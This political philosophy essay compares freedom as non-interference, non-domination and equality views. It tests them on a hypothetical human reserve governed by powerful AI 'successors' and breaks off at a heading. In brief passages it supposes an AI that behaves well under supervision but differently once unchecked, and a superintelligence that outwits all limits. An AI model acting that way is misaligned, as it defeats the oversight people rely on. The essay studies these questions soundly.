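Looking at actions one at a time doesn't tell us how free someone is overall. A highwayman who demands your money or your life leaves you able to keep your money, and able to go on living, but he makes sure that you can't do both. Carter and Kramer therefore count *combinations* of actions that a person could perform together or one after another. Your overall freedom depends on how many combinations are open to you, and each counts in proportion to the chance that nobody will prevent it. If we leave out some complications,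 such as how to count combinations of unfreedoms, the measure is a fraction:

overall freedom = (the sum, over all combinations, of the chance that no one prevents each) ÷ (the number of combinations that would be open if no one prevented any)

Kramer leaves mere inabilities out of the fraction for a technical reason. Each of us has infinitely many of them, since nobody can fly around the Milky Way once, twice, or any other number of times, and a fraction that included them would be useless.

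### A slave who has to flatter his master

Suppose a slave makes three decisions in a day. In the morning he can flatter his master or not, at noon he can speak his mind in the market or keep quiet, and in the evening he can visit his brother across town or stay at home. That gives eight possible plans for the day.

A slave has a master who never gags anybody but dislikes outspoken slaves. If the slave speaks his mind, there is a 90 per cent chance that the master will lock him in for the evening, or 10 per cent if the slave has flattered him first. Another master in the same town doesn't care about flattery or frankness, and on any evening there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that he will lock his slave in. The table gives the chance that each plan will go ahead without anyone preventing it.

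| Plan for the day | Master who wants flattery | Master who doesn't care |
|---|---|---|
| Flatter, speak out, visit brother | 0.9 | 0.999 |
| Don't flatter, speak out, visit brother | 0.1 | 0.999 |
| Keep quiet and visit brother (two plans, with and without flattery) | 1 each | 0.999 each |
| Stay at home in the evening (four plans) | 1 each | 1 each |
| **Total out of 8** | **7** | **7.996** |

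The slave who has to flatter scores 7 out of 8, or 87.5 per cent, while a citizen whom nobody would lock in scores 100 per cent. The slave can say whatever he likes at noon, but he can hardly ever speak his mind without flattering anyone and then go to see his brother. To calculate this loss, we only need to know how the master would respond to each plan, and we don't need the idea of domination.

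The slave loses only 12.5 per cent partly because the example covers a single evening. If the master locked him in for ten evenings instead, there would be 4,096 plans and the slave's score would fall to about 75 per cent. Among the plans in which he speaks out without flattering anyone, it would be about 10 per cent. Real masters also punished far more than frankness, and each further act that a master would punish rules out more plans.

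The table also shows how Carter and Kramer answer the republican charge that, if freedom is non-interference, a slave can liberate himself by ingratiation. The plan of flattering, speaking out and visiting his brother already had a 90 per cent chance before the slave began it. When he flatters his master, he carries out the first part of that plan and doesn't gain a new one. Moen (2020), in *The Republican Dilemma*, reports Kramer's example of a large bully, Barry, who won't let Ernest eat an apple until Ernest has abased himself for a while. Ernest was always free to eat the apple later, after grovelling, and he never became free to eat it straight away. Moen compares this to having to work and save before you can buy a house. Saving doesn't make you free to buy it, because buying it later was already open to you.

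Pettit has replied that this observation may soften the difficulty for his opponents but does not remove it. Moen thinks it removes the difficulty completely. He seems to be right about the arithmetic, since flattery can't raise a score that already takes the flattery into account. But this account treats the slave's flattery and the house buyer's saving alike, as just preliminary steps. If having to please a particular person before you can safely speak is a special kind of unfreedom, the score doesn't capture it. Carter and Kramer could agree that grovelling is worse than saving, and explain that it is worse because it is degrading.

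The simplified fraction also gives every plan equal weight, although speaking your mind matters more than choosing where to spend the evening. Goldwater (2020), in *Freedom and Actual Interference*, notes that measures based on the number of opportunities seem to assume that how significant each one is doesn't matter, and that no measure of freedom has won general agreement. This is a problem for anyone who wants exact scores, but it matters less when comparing two people if one has every option the other has and more.

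### The master who doesn't care

The right-hand column of the table shows the real disagreement. The indifferent master has as much power as the other master, but his slave loses only 0.05 per cent. Republicans will say that both slaves are unfree.

Kramer defends the low figure with the example of a man who is strong enough to mistreat everybody around him but is too shy and reclusive ever to do so. His strength need not be physical, since he might have the lineage or talent to attract an army of loyal followers if he wanted one. His neighbours don't adjust their behaviour to his wishes, and there is almost no chance that he will seriously encroach on them. Republicans have to say that he has severely curtailed his neighbours' freedom, and Kramer thinks this distorts the situation.

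As with the recluse, there is almost no chance that the successors will override the people of the reserve, and that is what matters to Kramer. By Carter and Kramer's measure, the successors therefore take away almost none of these people's freedom. The reserve's own government takes away much more, because its speed limits, taxes and prisons close off combinations of actions every day, and the measure makes no exception for laws that people have voted for. Republicans would rank the two the other way round. Carter and Kramer can answer that the laws may still be worth having, and may even increase freedom on balance. A speed limit rules out a few plans, but it also keeps people from being run over, which would rule out nearly all of their plans.

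### Actual, possible or probable interference

Robert Goodin and Frank Jackson reached a similar view by asking when fear is reasonable. Their paper *Freedom from Fear* (2007), which Goldwater quotes, opens with homeowners who want to paint their house white, but a city ordinance forbids it. Goodin and Jackson consider three ways of deciding what takes away the owners' freedom.

An *actualist* thinks that only actual obstacles matter, so the owners lose no freedom until the constable knocks at the door. Goodin and Jackson reply that the ordinance had already affected the owners' freedom long before that. A *possibilist* thinks that any possible obstacle matters, so the owners should be afraid if there is any chance that a constable will appear. Goodin and Jackson call this fear premature. They recommend *probabilism*, on which freedom is the absence of "any probable external impediments to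 action". On this view, the owners should find out how likely the city is to enforce the ordinance before they become afraid.

This is persuasive as advice about fear, but it is less clear that it settles what freedom is. Republicans can agree that fearing a kindly master would be silly and still say that he decides what his slave may do. In the house example, also, the city might well stop the owners if they started painting. Defenders of all the theories can treat that as a loss of freedom, so the example doesn't test the probability view of power that nobody is disposed to use.

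In *Freedom and Probability*, his reply to Goodin and Jackson, Pettit says he does not want republicans to be possibilists. Moen reports that Pettit thinks it would be "utterly irrational" to demand protection that makes interference impossible. Pettit wants interference to carry penalties that would deter people. He gives no figure for how reliable the penalties must be and thinks this depends on context, much as it does when epistemologists ask how easily a true belief could have been false and still count as knowledge. A burglar can occasionally succeed by chance without his victim being systematically vulnerable.

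So probability does have a place in Pettit's theory, but with a restriction. A low chance of interference doesn't make you free if it is low only because the other person happens to like you, or because you have charmed him. This position is a *bounded* probabilism. A simple formula, which is not Pettit's own, helps to explain the restriction:

chance of interference = (chance that he would like to interfere) × (chance that he does so, if he would like to)

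On the probability view, only the overall chance of interference matters, which is the product of the chance that someone wants to interfere and the chance that he does so if he wants to. Pettit is mainly interested in the second chance, which laws, penalties and the means of self-defence can reduce, whereas goodwill reduces only the first. In the cases of the kindly master and the successors, the first chance is tiny but the second is close to 1.

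Defenders of the probability view argue that goodwill should count. If you are deciding whether to plan your life around a possible interference, the other person's willingness to interfere is as relevant as his ability to do so. A common republican answer is that goodwill is fragile, because its holder can change his attitude whenever he pleases. But the probability view already accounts for this. If a master is likely to turn nasty next year, the chance of interference is higher than it looks today, and the slave is less free than he seems. Fragility is therefore a reason to estimate the chance carefully, not to reject the view. This leaves Pettit to fall back on his principle that a choice isn't your own if it depends on someone else's will. He admits that power is less intense when its holder is less likely to use it, but he thinks its mere existence still makes people unfree.

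### Whether the two conceptions disagree in practice

According to Carter's *equivalent-judgments thesis*, freedom as non-domination and freedom as non-interference are different concepts, but they lead to the same judgments about how free people are and which institutions would make them freer. People with unchecked power tend to use it, or to get their way because others expect them to use it. So someone who only wants to keep as many combinations of actions open as possible will also want laws against slavery, protection for wives and limits on what employers can do.

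Moen tested this thesis on several kinds of relationship that republicans regard as domination without interference. In some, the master would stop the slave if he tried to do something. In others, the master would let the slave act but punish him afterwards, or he requires flattery beforehand. In all these cases some combinations of actions are unavailable to the slave, so both sides judge him less free. The two sides can disagree only where the master would let the slave do as he liked without punishing him or requiring flattery.

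Moen argues that Pettit's theory doesn't lead to a different judgment even there. Protection strong enough to pass Pettit's eyeball test lets people do all the things they couldn't do if they had to fear or defer to anyone, so it also increases freedom as Carter and Kramer measure it. Republicans would reach a different judgment only if they demanded protection against interference so improbable that it has no effect on what anyone can do.

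That extra protection can leave people with fewer options. A government could put security checks in every public place to prevent a kind of attack that almost never happens. Some options would become more secure, but people would have fewer overall. By Carter and Kramer's measure, the checks are worthwhile only if the threat is credible and severe enough. The philosopher Christian List, whom Moen discusses, imagines two societies that pose the same problem on a larger scale. One has redistributive taxes and an extensive welfare state, while the other has a minimal state and relies on informal charity. People have more options in the charitable society, and most of them would rather live there, but their options are less secure. Republicans who always put security first must still choose the welfare state.

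In his 2023 article, Moen adds that institutions demanding enough to make republican freedom distinctive would also require citizens to conform to a life of political engagement. A state that required this would no longer be neutral between different ideas of the good life. He concludes that republicans must either give up their claim to a distinctive ideal or accept an unattractive one. In *Introduction*, which opens a symposium on Moen's book, Cass (2025) suggests that republicans can resist the charge that their ideal isn't distinctive.

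Carter's thesis is most plausible for societies in which power tempts people to use it, and the successors feel no such temptation. On Pettit's definition they dominate everyone in the reserve, but on Carter and Kramer's measure they take away hardly any freedom. The two conceptions could also lead to different recommendations. Suppose the successors could permanently give up their power to override the reserve, but only by dismantling machines that also supply its medicines. Republicans would have a strong reason to favor this, though they might still decide that losing the medicines was too great a harm. Carter and Kramer would compare the plans people lose when they fall ill with those they might lose to an override, and would recommend keeping the machines if an override was unlikely enough.

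### Slavery as actual interference

Even a slave whose master lets him do anything lacks some options, because other people enforce the law that makes him a slave. As Moen notes, they will stop him from voting, running for public office, or making a contract without his master's approval. But a slave with a sufficiently benevolent master might have more overall freedom than a very poor citizen. The philosopher Fabian Wendt concludes that slavery as such is wrong because it denies self-ownership, not because it takes away freedom.

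Goldwater defends freedom as non-interference differently. He thinks Carter and Kramer conceded too much to Pettit by agreeing that a slave might escape actual interference, since they then had to rely on the probability of interference. In his view, every slave is necessarily interfered with all the time.

His argument starts from a prisoner who sits quietly in his cell. The walls restrict what he can do for as long as he is inside. If they interfered with him only when he pushed against them, he could free himself by keeping still, which is absurd. Glass is fragile even when it isn't breaking, and a wall can likewise actually block someone's way when nobody is walking into it. Goldwater thinks laws work the same way. If murder is illegal, I am unfree to commit it even if I don't plan to, and a Mafia boss's permission doesn't make me any freer.

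A slave whose master supposedly never interferes might want to leave, or might refuse to let anyone sell his children. If the master allows him everything, including the choice not to be a slave, he is no longer a slave. If the master or the law stops him, he suffers interference. Goldwater suspects that we can imagine a slave who never meets with interference only by imagining one who never wants any of these things. That would confuse the slave who has a kindly master with the slave who has learned to be content, and even Berlin denied that contentment could make anyone free.

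This is a good objection to Pettit's example, but it works because slavery comes with a legal system that closes options whatever the individual master is like. It doesn't show that every unused power is a kind of interference. Goldwater accepts that an unenforced law need not take away freedom, just as a wall doesn't when a prisoner can easily get through it, and he says the same about guards who decide to let a prisoner go. Inside the reserve, the successors resemble guards who would let everybody pass, so his account gives no reason to say that their power actually interferes with people's decisions there.

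The successors presumably hold the land outside the reserve. If they would turn back people who tried to settle there, the border interferes with everybody in the reserve, including those who have never thought of leaving. On Goldwater's view it does so all the time, as a prison wall does. But a closed border need not make the reserve a prison, because national borders and garden fences also keep us out of places. How much freedom the humans lose depends on how large and varied the reserve is, and on what lies beyond it. If they could leave whenever they liked, the border would not reduce their freedom in this way.

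Goldwater's question about the slave who wants to stop being a slave also applies here. The people of the reserve might vote to build defences strong enough to keep the successors out. If the successors would sabotage the project, they are policing at least one choice, and their promise never to override the reserve is false. If they would let it go ahead and it would succeed, their power lasts only as long as the humans choose not to end it. If they would let it go ahead but it would fail because humans aren't clever or rich enough, Kramer would call the failure a mere inability, like his own failure to run a three-minute mile, unless the successors had done something to keep the humans weak or poor. A republican will find this unsatisfying, since the humans' inability to protect themselves is what makes the successors' power uncontrolled.

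### How small chances add up

On the probability view, much depends on how the chance of an override changes over time. If it is 1 in 10,000 every year, somebody who lives in the reserve for 80 years has about a 0.8 per cent chance of seeing one. The chance of at least one override in *n* years is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ, or about 9.5 per cent over 1,000 years and 63 per cent over 10,000.

The total is much lower if the yearly chance starts at 1 in 10,000 and halves every century, perhaps because the successors become more settled in their habits. The first century contributes about 1 per cent, the second about half a per cent, and the third about a quarter of a per cent. The total stays under 2 per cent, however long the reserve lasts.

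Uncertainty about what the successors are like has a similar effect. Suppose humans are 99 per cent sure that the successors would never override anything, and think there is a 1 per cent chance that they are a less reliable kind of agent, with a 1 in 100 chance of an override each year. The chance of an override this year is again 1 in 10,000. But the chance that an override ever happens can't exceed 1 per cent, because that is the chance that the successors are unreliable. Each year without an override is also some evidence that they are reliable, so after a century without one, the humans should put the chance for the following year at about 1 in 27,000.

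| Chance of at least one override within | 80 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same yearly chance throughout | 0.8% | 9.5% | 63% |
| Yearly chance halves every century | 0.8% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 1% chance that the successors are unreliable | 0.6% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

Republicans would give the same verdict on all three rows, since the humans have no check on the successors in any of them. A defender of the probability view should care a lot about which row is right, at least when considering the reserve as a community meant to last. The difference matters little to any one resident, because nobody in the table faces a risk above 1 per cent in her lifetime.

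These are the chances that an override will happen at all, and they don't measure how much freedom it would take away. If the successors vetoed a single planning decision and then left the humans alone again, even the 63 per cent chance in the top row would mean a trivial loss. If the first override ended self-government for good, a constant yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 would leave the humans governing themselves for about 6,300 of the next 10,000 years on average. "Never override" therefore covers very different risks, which the probability view has to treat differently.

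Humans could not estimate the yearly chance of an override from the reserve's history alone. If something has not happened in *n* years and its yearly chance is constant, a standard statistical rule puts the upper limit on that chance at roughly 3/*n*, with 95 per cent confidence. A century without an override would therefore rule out only yearly chances above about 3 per cent, and ruling out chances above 1 in 10,000 would take some 30,000 years without one. The humans would need other evidence, such as knowledge of how the successors acquired their aims, or tests in which the successors had both the opportunity and some reason to overstep. Counts of how often earlier AI systems went beyond their instructions would also help, but they would give a rate per task instead of per year, and would mostly cover systems that people could still correct or switch off. An AI system might behave well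 under supervision and differently once it knows that nobody can stop it. If the humans thought there was even a 1 per cent chance that such a difference had badly misled them, that doubt would affect their estimate far more than the difference between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000.

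## The equality view: the objection is to being ranked as an inferior

Republicans and defenders of the probability view disagree about how much freedom the kindly master takes from his slave. Niko Kolodny, a philosopher at Berkeley, thinks the slave's main complaint is instead that another human being is his master, and so ranks above him. Kolodny calls this subordination. He discussed it in "Being under the Power of Others", a chapter of *Republicanism and the Future of Democracy* (edited by Elazar and Rousselière), and gave the full theory in his book *The Pecking Order* (2023). On this theory, everyone has a claim against being set beneath another person in a social hierarchy, and slavery and caste are the extreme cases.

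### Complaints that remain when nobody is harmed

Kolodny argues partly by elimination. According to Wilson's (2024) review of Kolodny's book *The Pecking Order*, he sorts most of our claims on other people into two groups. We can ask them not to invade our bodies or property, and to improve our lives when that wouldn't burden them too much. He then tries to show that these two groups of claims can't fully explain complaints most people recognise, such as those about discrimination or corruption.

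Kolodny's main example is the state. He thinks a state that provided for everybody as well as it could, and used force only to protect people's rights, would still have to justify itself to the people it governed. Sharp (2023), in *What's Wrong with Social Hierarchy?*, reports that Kolodny thinks this is true even of a state that used no force at all. The remaining complaint is that some people have vast and inescapable power over others.

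The successors resemble this imaginary state, since they treat the humans well and invade nobody. If Kolodny's argument works, the people in the reserve could have a complaint even if they lose no freedom worth mentioning. But the argument depends on our sharing his reaction to the imaginary state. Sharp notes that Kolodny himself recognises another response, becoming more sceptical about the familiar complaints.

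In a smaller example, a boss tells an employee to wash the boss's car or be fired. Kolodny says the boss doesn't interfere with the employee, because he doesn't touch the employee's body or property and the employee isn't entitled to the job. The demand still seems objectionable, so Kolodny concludes that republicans define the relevant power too narrowly. Icardi (2025), in *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination*, replies that this is an ordinary threat, because the employee could keep his job without washing the car before the boss spoke, and now he can't. She seems right about this example, since Pettit counts credible threats as interference.

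### How power makes someone an inferior

Kolodny describes three advantages that one person, Hyman, may have over another, Loman. Hyman may have power over Loman, as a master has over a slave. Hyman may have more power over other people than Loman has over them. Or others may show Hyman more respect and courtesy than they show Loman, and be more willing to serve his interests, though he has done nothing to deserve it. Kolodny calls this last advantage a disparity of regard.

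Greater power does not subordinate anybody by itself. As Pettit summarises the theory, it does so in three ways, and any one of them is enough:

- Hyman *exercises* the power.
- Hyman *endorses* it. He welcomes it, exploits it (by accepting gifts meant to placate him, for example), wants Loman to submit to it, or wants other people to think more highly of him because of it.
- Loman *submits* to it. He worries about how Hyman might use it, feels grateful to Hyman for using it kindly or not at all, or behaves as though he had these feelings, whether or not he means it.

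This makes subordination depend on people's attitudes in a way that domination does not. Pettit says that, for Kolodny, the people involved must register the difference in power, but the power need not be real as long as they believe in it. If the successors secretly dismantled every means they had of overriding the reserve, they would no longer dominate the humans, but humans who continued to believe in the power and bow to it could still be subordinate.

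A kindly master who never gives an order can easily subordinate his slave in the other two ways. He probably likes being a master, and may enjoy his neighbours' admiration for how well he treats his slaves. The slave may go to bed thankful for another quiet day. Kolodny lists such thankfulness as a form of submission, even though nobody has demanded it.

In the reserve, the successors neither use their power nor welcome it, which leaves only the humans' submission to consider. Suppose the humans hold a festival every spring to thank the successors for another year without an override. The festival is submission in Kolodny's sense, even if it embarrasses the successors. If the successors also collected gifts at the festival, they would probably be exploiting their power. Thanking them for a new medicine seems different, because people thank doctors for medicine without submitting to them.

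The probability view treats successors who enjoy such a festival the same as successors who wish the humans would stop holding it, if both are equally unlikely to override anything. The equality view distinguishes between them, as many people would. Most of us would mind living under a being that liked having us at its mercy, even if we were certain it would never use its power.

### What makes a difference in power harmless

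People obey teachers, referees and bus drivers without becoming their inferiors in any troubling sense. Kolodny explains this by *tempering factors*, which make a difference in power less objectionable or not objectionable at all. The table lists the main ones. The examples of flight attendants and teachers are Icardi's.

| Tempering factor | An ordinary case | The successors' power over the reserve |
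|---|---|---|
| It is episodic | A stranger has the upper hand in a single encounter | It is permanent |
| It applies only in a certain setting | Flight attendants can give passengers instructions on a plane | It applies everywhere |
| It covers only certain matters | Teachers can set homework but can't tell students whom to marry | It covers every decision |
| The weaker party can easily escape it | A customer can go to another shop | The humans have nowhere to go |
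| The two are equals in some other recognised relationship | An employer and a clerk each have one vote in the same town | The case doesn't say |

Almost nothing tempers the successors' power, so if the humans do submit to it, their subordination is of the serious kind. The last row gives the most reason for hope. Successors and humans might sit as equals on a court that settled disputes between them, or belong to a scientific academy that gave every member one vote. That would probably not be enough. A master and slave who sang in the same choir would be equals for an hour a week, but the slave would still be subject to his master's power.

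Icardi quotes Kolodny as saying that differences of power don't create objectionable hierarchy without a disparity of regard. Benevolent successors might therefore avoid the objection by showing the humans as much respect as they show each other. The humans could even think the successors' advice better than their own mayor's without making themselves inferiors, if the advice really was better, because Kolodny objects only to unearned regard.

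Kolodny admits that ordinary tempering factors hardly apply to the state, which is also permanent, far-reaching and hard to escape. He adds further conditions for the state, including that impersonal reasons must justify the officials' power and that officials should have no more discretion than those reasons require. People subject to the power should also have as much opportunity as anybody else to influence how officials use it. This condition, which he calls Equal Influence, is central to his case for democracy. But it is not enough by itself. As Sharp observes, a slave who could vote for his next master, along with a million other slaves, would still be a slave. Letting the humans elect the successor in charge of overrides would likewise achieve little unless other conditions limited what that successor could do.

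The successors could choose to meet several of these conditions, for instance by resolving to consider an override only for impersonal reasons. Pettit complains that Kolodny doesn't make clear whether officials must be *forced* to meet the conditions or need only be disposed to, and suspects that Kolodny thinks a disposition is enough. If so, the successors could temper their power just by being the kind of agents they already are.

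### The husband who regrets his power

Pettit's main example against Kolodny is the marriage in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*. In the play, Torvald forbids his wife Nora to eat macaroons and calls her his little skylark, so he exercises his power over her and enjoys it. Pettit's Torvald, however, means well and may regret that power. Pettit says that Torvald's change of heart is enough to solve Nora's problem if the problem is subordination, but that she needs different laws if it is domination.

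Pettit adds that the weaker party could also end subordination, by refusing to submit. He thinks this has an unwelcome consequence. If subordination is a serious evil and Nora can end it by becoming indifferent or defiant, it seems that she ought to, and that she has herself to blame if she doesn't. Republicans don't demand this of her.

Pettit moves too quickly in his first claim. If Torvald regrets his power, he no longer endorses it, and if he also leaves it unused, that rules out two of Kolodny's three ways. But Nora may still submit to it. If she feels lucky to have such a lenient husband, she is grateful to him for not using his power, which Kolodny counts as submission. So Torvald's regret solves her problem only if she also stops feeling grateful.

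Kolodny also has an objection to the law itself. In *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation* (2025), a reply to three critics, he imagines a society that announces harsher punishments for assaulting white people than for assaulting Black people, though the two punishments deter equally well. White people gain no power from this, but the law still shows less regard for Black people. A law that gives husbands power over their wives could insult Nora in the same way, whatever her husband thinks of it, so she could campaign against it on Kolodny's grounds.

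Pettit still has a good point about the marriage itself. If Torvald takes no pleasure in his power and never uses it, and Nora neither fears him nor feels indebted to him, Kolodny's theory implies that he does not subordinate her by having it. Republicans will say that he could still shut her out of her own house tomorrow. Readers who think nothing is wrong *between these two people* will find Kolodny's verdict attractive and will want to blame only the lawmakers. Wilson, who mostly admires the theory, thinks Kolodny is right that people's disposition not to endorse their own power is essential.

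Pettit's point about defiance seems weaker in the case of slavery than in the case of the reserve. A slave who became openly defiant would usually provoke his master into exercising his power, and that would make him subordinate. He could hardly blame himself for having been cautious. In the reserve, defiance is safe because the successors won't react to it. A resident who neither fears them nor is grateful for being left alone isn't subordinate to them, but her neighbour who lights a candle to them every evening is. Pettit would say that the successors dominate both residents equally.

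So if Kolodny's theory applies to the successors at all, and they neither use nor welcome their power, the humans' rank is largely up to the humans. This may be the right result, because people who don't care what the successors think of them don't seem to be living as anyone's inferiors. Or it may make the objection too easy to remove, since everyone could learn not to care and the successors would still have just as much power.

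### Gädeke: power with a society behind it

Gädeke agrees with Kolodny that the problem is mainly about status, but disagrees with him about regret. She holds that domination is a position someone occupies, not something he does. If a society gives husbands power over their wives, a husband there dominates his wife whether he welcomes his privileges or resents them, so the regretful Torvald still dominates Nora.

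Gädeke arrives at this view through the example of a mugger in a park. If the capacity to interfere is enough for domination, he seems to dominate everyone he could shoot, including a sunbather who hasn't noticed him. If he dominates only the person at whom he points his gun, then domination is just interference. She concludes that to know whether he dominates anyone, we also need to know what would happen if somebody turned up or called the police.

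In a society that punishes all mugging, a mugger has what Gädeke calls an opportunistic capacity, which disappears as soon as circumstances turn against him. He is dangerous but dominates nobody. If the society instead tolerates the mugging of women, the same man can rob a woman in front of witnesses and get away with it, so he dominates the women he has noticed. He does not dominate the men, because he would be punished for robbing them. His power over women depends on many other people, whom Gädeke calls peripheral agents, such as the policeman who doesn't write down the complaint or the neighbour who asks the victim what she was doing there.

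These social norms also affect women who have no particular man to fear. Even if a woman lives and works only among women, her society may still treat men as the people who decide what her behaviour means. Gädeke calls this *systemic* domination, in contrast to the *interpersonal* domination of a wife by her husband.

Icardi uses Gädeke's account to defend republicans against Kolodny, who had charged that they count exposure to any possible interference as domination. Gädeke counts only power that a social structure sustains. Icardi also thinks Gädeke can explain complaints that Kolodny can't. For example, an unemployed worker may be at the bottom of a hierarchy even though no particular employer is above her, but Kolodny says that Hyman can't have power *over* Loman to the extent that they don't interact.

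In his reply, Kolodny welcomes Gädeke's account as a theory of social hierarchy but denies that it is a theory of domination. He thinks the republican idea mixes two concerns, protection from invasion and opposition to hierarchy, and that Gädeke has separated out the second. To support this, he adapts her example of a cab driver who passes a Black person to pick up a white person further back in the line. He imagines a society without cabs, where drivers give lifts to white hitchhikers but never to Black ones. Refusing someone a lift doesn't seem to interfere with her choices, but white people clearly have an advantage.

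Kolodny says his own theory already covers such cases, because white people have more power over drivers than Black people have. His theory doesn't require a single superior, since in a caste system each member of the higher caste counts as a superior of each member of the lower. He also finds it odd to say that people dominate others whom they may have no power to affect, though he would accept calling those people a "dominant" group.

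Kolodny seems to have the better argument about labels, since Gädeke objects to exposure to interference only when it expresses a difference in status. His reply also gives him a plausible answer about the unemployed worker, who has less power than others in the same economy. But he doesn't discuss the disagreement over attitudes. Gädeke thinks a status can be unequal even if its holder hates it and the people beneath him have stopped caring, while Kolodny seems to think that greater power alone can't make a status unequal in such a case.

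The successors would keep their power over the reserve even if the humans called for help, so it is not opportunistic. If the successors disliked having this power, that would be as irrelevant as Torvald's regret. Gädeke's theory therefore seems to imply that the arrangement is wrong, but she declines to apply it to cases like this one. She thinks of status and domination as practices among humans, and sets aside the possibility of a deity or an alien so powerful that it needs no human support.

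Her theory could extend to a *society* of successors. If each could override the reserve only because the others wouldn't stop it, the others would be its peripheral agents, and their customs would be the structure that keeps the humans powerless. A single successor whose power needed nobody's cooperation would be much more like the deity. But it would be strange if a thousand successors dominated the humans and one with the same powers did not.

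### Whether an AI can be anyone's superior

Kolodny's theory has a similar restriction. He holds, and repeats in his reply to his critics, that only individual, natural persons can stand in relations of superiority and inferiority. To say that you rank beneath a corporation or a state would be "a kind of category mistake", because a person and an organisation don't have places in the same ranking. A citizen who objects to the state's power is really objecting to the position of its officials, since the state is, "when the robes and badges are stripped away, other people."

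No other people are behind the successors' power. Read literally, Kolodny's condition therefore implies that the humans can't be the successors' inferiors, however much the humans flatter them, and even if the successors start issuing orders. It also implies that a country could abolish its citizens' subordination to officials by replacing every official with an AI system. This may be partly right, since people often mind being stopped by a traffic light less than being stopped by a policeman. But if the AI officials were proud of their position and expected petitioners to kneel, it would be hard to believe that the citizens' complaint had disappeared.

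Kolodny's reason for the condition doesn't obviously apply to AI systems. It makes little sense to compare yourself with a corporation because a corporation isn't another individual. A successor might be one, with its own aims and its own opinion of you. Hobbes, who helped popularize the phrase "natural person", used it for someone whose words and actions count as their own rather than another's, and a successor that acted on its own behalf might qualify. Kolodny's three ways of being subordinated would mostly apply too. A successor could exercise its power and humans could submit to it, even if philosophers never agreed on whether an AI system can welcome anything.

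Suppose a slave spends thirty years stepping aside for his master and laughing at his jokes, and everyone on the estate knows the master is a machine. The slave's days are the same as they would be under a human master. If he would have a complaint about how he lives under a human master, it is difficult to see why he should lose it because his master is a machine.

The best defence of the restriction may be Kolodny's suggestion that our dislike of subordination descends from the pecking orders of other social animals. A hen has a rank among the other hens. The farmer decides when she eats and when she dies, but he has no place in that ranking. Humans might similarly have a rank only among humans, with the successors outside it. People who kneel before a god they believe in don't generally think the god has wronged them by being greater than they are. The comparison would rescue Kolodny's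 condition, but it would be little comfort to anyone in the reserve, since a hen is no better off being controlled by a farmer than by a higher-ranking hen.

To decide between these arguments, we would need to know why subordination is bad. Claims to a better life rest on an interest in flourishing, but Sharp complains that Kolodny names no comparable interest behind the claim against inferiority. Sharp admits that he doesn't know what a deeper justification would look like. Valliere's *Hierarchy and Anarchy* appeals to a basic human interest in avoiding relations of inferiority, but this mostly restates the claim. If the interest is in living without having to grovel, an AI master can damage it as badly as a human one, but if it is in being the equal of one's fellow human beings, the successors can't damage it merely by being powerful.

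The condition is probably too narrow for successors who deal with humans face to face, give them instructions and have opinions about them. It is more plausible for a remote system that nobody talks to. Kolodny has a separate reason to find no subordination there, because on his view superiors and inferiors must interact or belong to the same society. He would say the same about Kramer's powerful recluse, whom Icardi describes as a gentle giant living on a hill.

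Even on a literal reading of the condition, Kolodny has two possible objections to the reserve. He accepts that being subject to an "alien power" may be objectionable apart from any ranking, though he thinks subordination is the more obvious evil. The successors' power could also create rankings among the humans. If the successors listened to one family more than to the rest, that family could get roads moved and rivals ignored, and its neighbours would soon be careful about what they said to it. The neighbours would then rank below other humans, and Kolodny could object to that without deciding what the successors are.

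## Friendly superintelligence as a master: Sparrow's argument and Luck's reply

Kolodny doubts that anything except a human being can rank above us. On Pettit's theory, a master need only be an agent with uncontrolled power, so a machine could be everyone's master. Robert Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that a superintelligence would be such a master, however kindly it treated us.

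Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, starts from a remark that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky made to *Life* magazine in 1970. Once computers had control, Minsky said, humans would survive at their sufferance, and "if we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Many people who take this prospect seriously work on the Friendly AI problem, which is how to make sure that a system far more intelligent than any human goes on caring about human interests. Sparrow finds it hard to judge whether such a system will ever arrive, but he argues that if one did, solving the Friendly AI problem would not stop it from being our master.

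### Why kindness and consultation would not be enough

Sparrow adopts Pettit's 1997 definition of domination unchanged. He argues that a pet free to roam the house still runs and plays only as long as its owner allows it, and that humans living beside a friendly superintelligence would be in the same position. He then considers how someone working on friendly AI could reply.

One reply is that a friendly AI would interfere with us only in our own interests. Sparrow answers that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. In his view, power that serves our interests is compatible with our freedom only if we could resist it.

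Another reply is that the AI could ask us what we want, listen to our debates and then carry out our decisions, as an executive carries out the will of a legislature. Sparrow partly agrees, since people can use AI as a tool for reaching their own goals. But he holds that power is compatible with liberty only when it is "hostage to reason". He takes this to mean that a government must justify what it does in terms that citizens accept, and that citizens who aren't convinced can stop it, if necessary by overthrowing it. An AI that consulted us would be listening to reason, but nobody could stop it.

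Sparrow doesn't have to prove that humans would be unable to restrain a superintelligence, because his opponents already assume it. They think friendliness is urgent because a superintelligence could outwit any attempt to limit it, so our only protection would be its wish not to hurt us. Republican theorists would call that dependence on its goodwill domination.

A people may pass the test of being able to overthrow its government even if, like most, it couldn't defeat its own army. Governments need clerks, soldiers and taxpayers, and a government that loses their cooperation loses most of its power. The successors need nobody in the reserve, so they could override the humans there just as easily if all of them went on strike.

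Some researchers want a guarantee that a friendly AI would never become unfriendly. Sparrow admits such a guarantee pushes republican intuitions "to their limits", but he thinks we would still be unfree as long as the AI could eat us if it wanted to. Whether an agent *could* do something it can never want to do is a difficult question.

Sparrow concludes that anyone who sees a real risk of superintelligence should reconsider whether it is wise to research AI at all. He says researchers who work on friendliness instead are distracting themselves.

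His definition covers the reserve, but the comparison with pets fits it less well. Owners breed, sell, neuter and put down their pets, so a dog's position is wrong in nearly as many separate ways as a slave's. People in the reserve elect governments and bring up their children as they think best. Someone who hates the idea of becoming a pet may not much mind living there, and only the republican argument itself could persuade her to object.

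Sparrow's practical conclusion also depends on how much freedom is worth, which he doesn't say. He allows that in some circumstances we perhaps should agree to become AI's pets, though he says the benefits would have to be spectacular. The writers he criticises do promise spectacular benefits. He suspects that they neglect the question of how much freedom is worth because they think of freedom as non-interference, and because technology fortunes pay for much of their work. Even if he is right, this doesn't help anyone compare a loss of freedom with, say, the end of most diseases.

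### Luck's reconstruction

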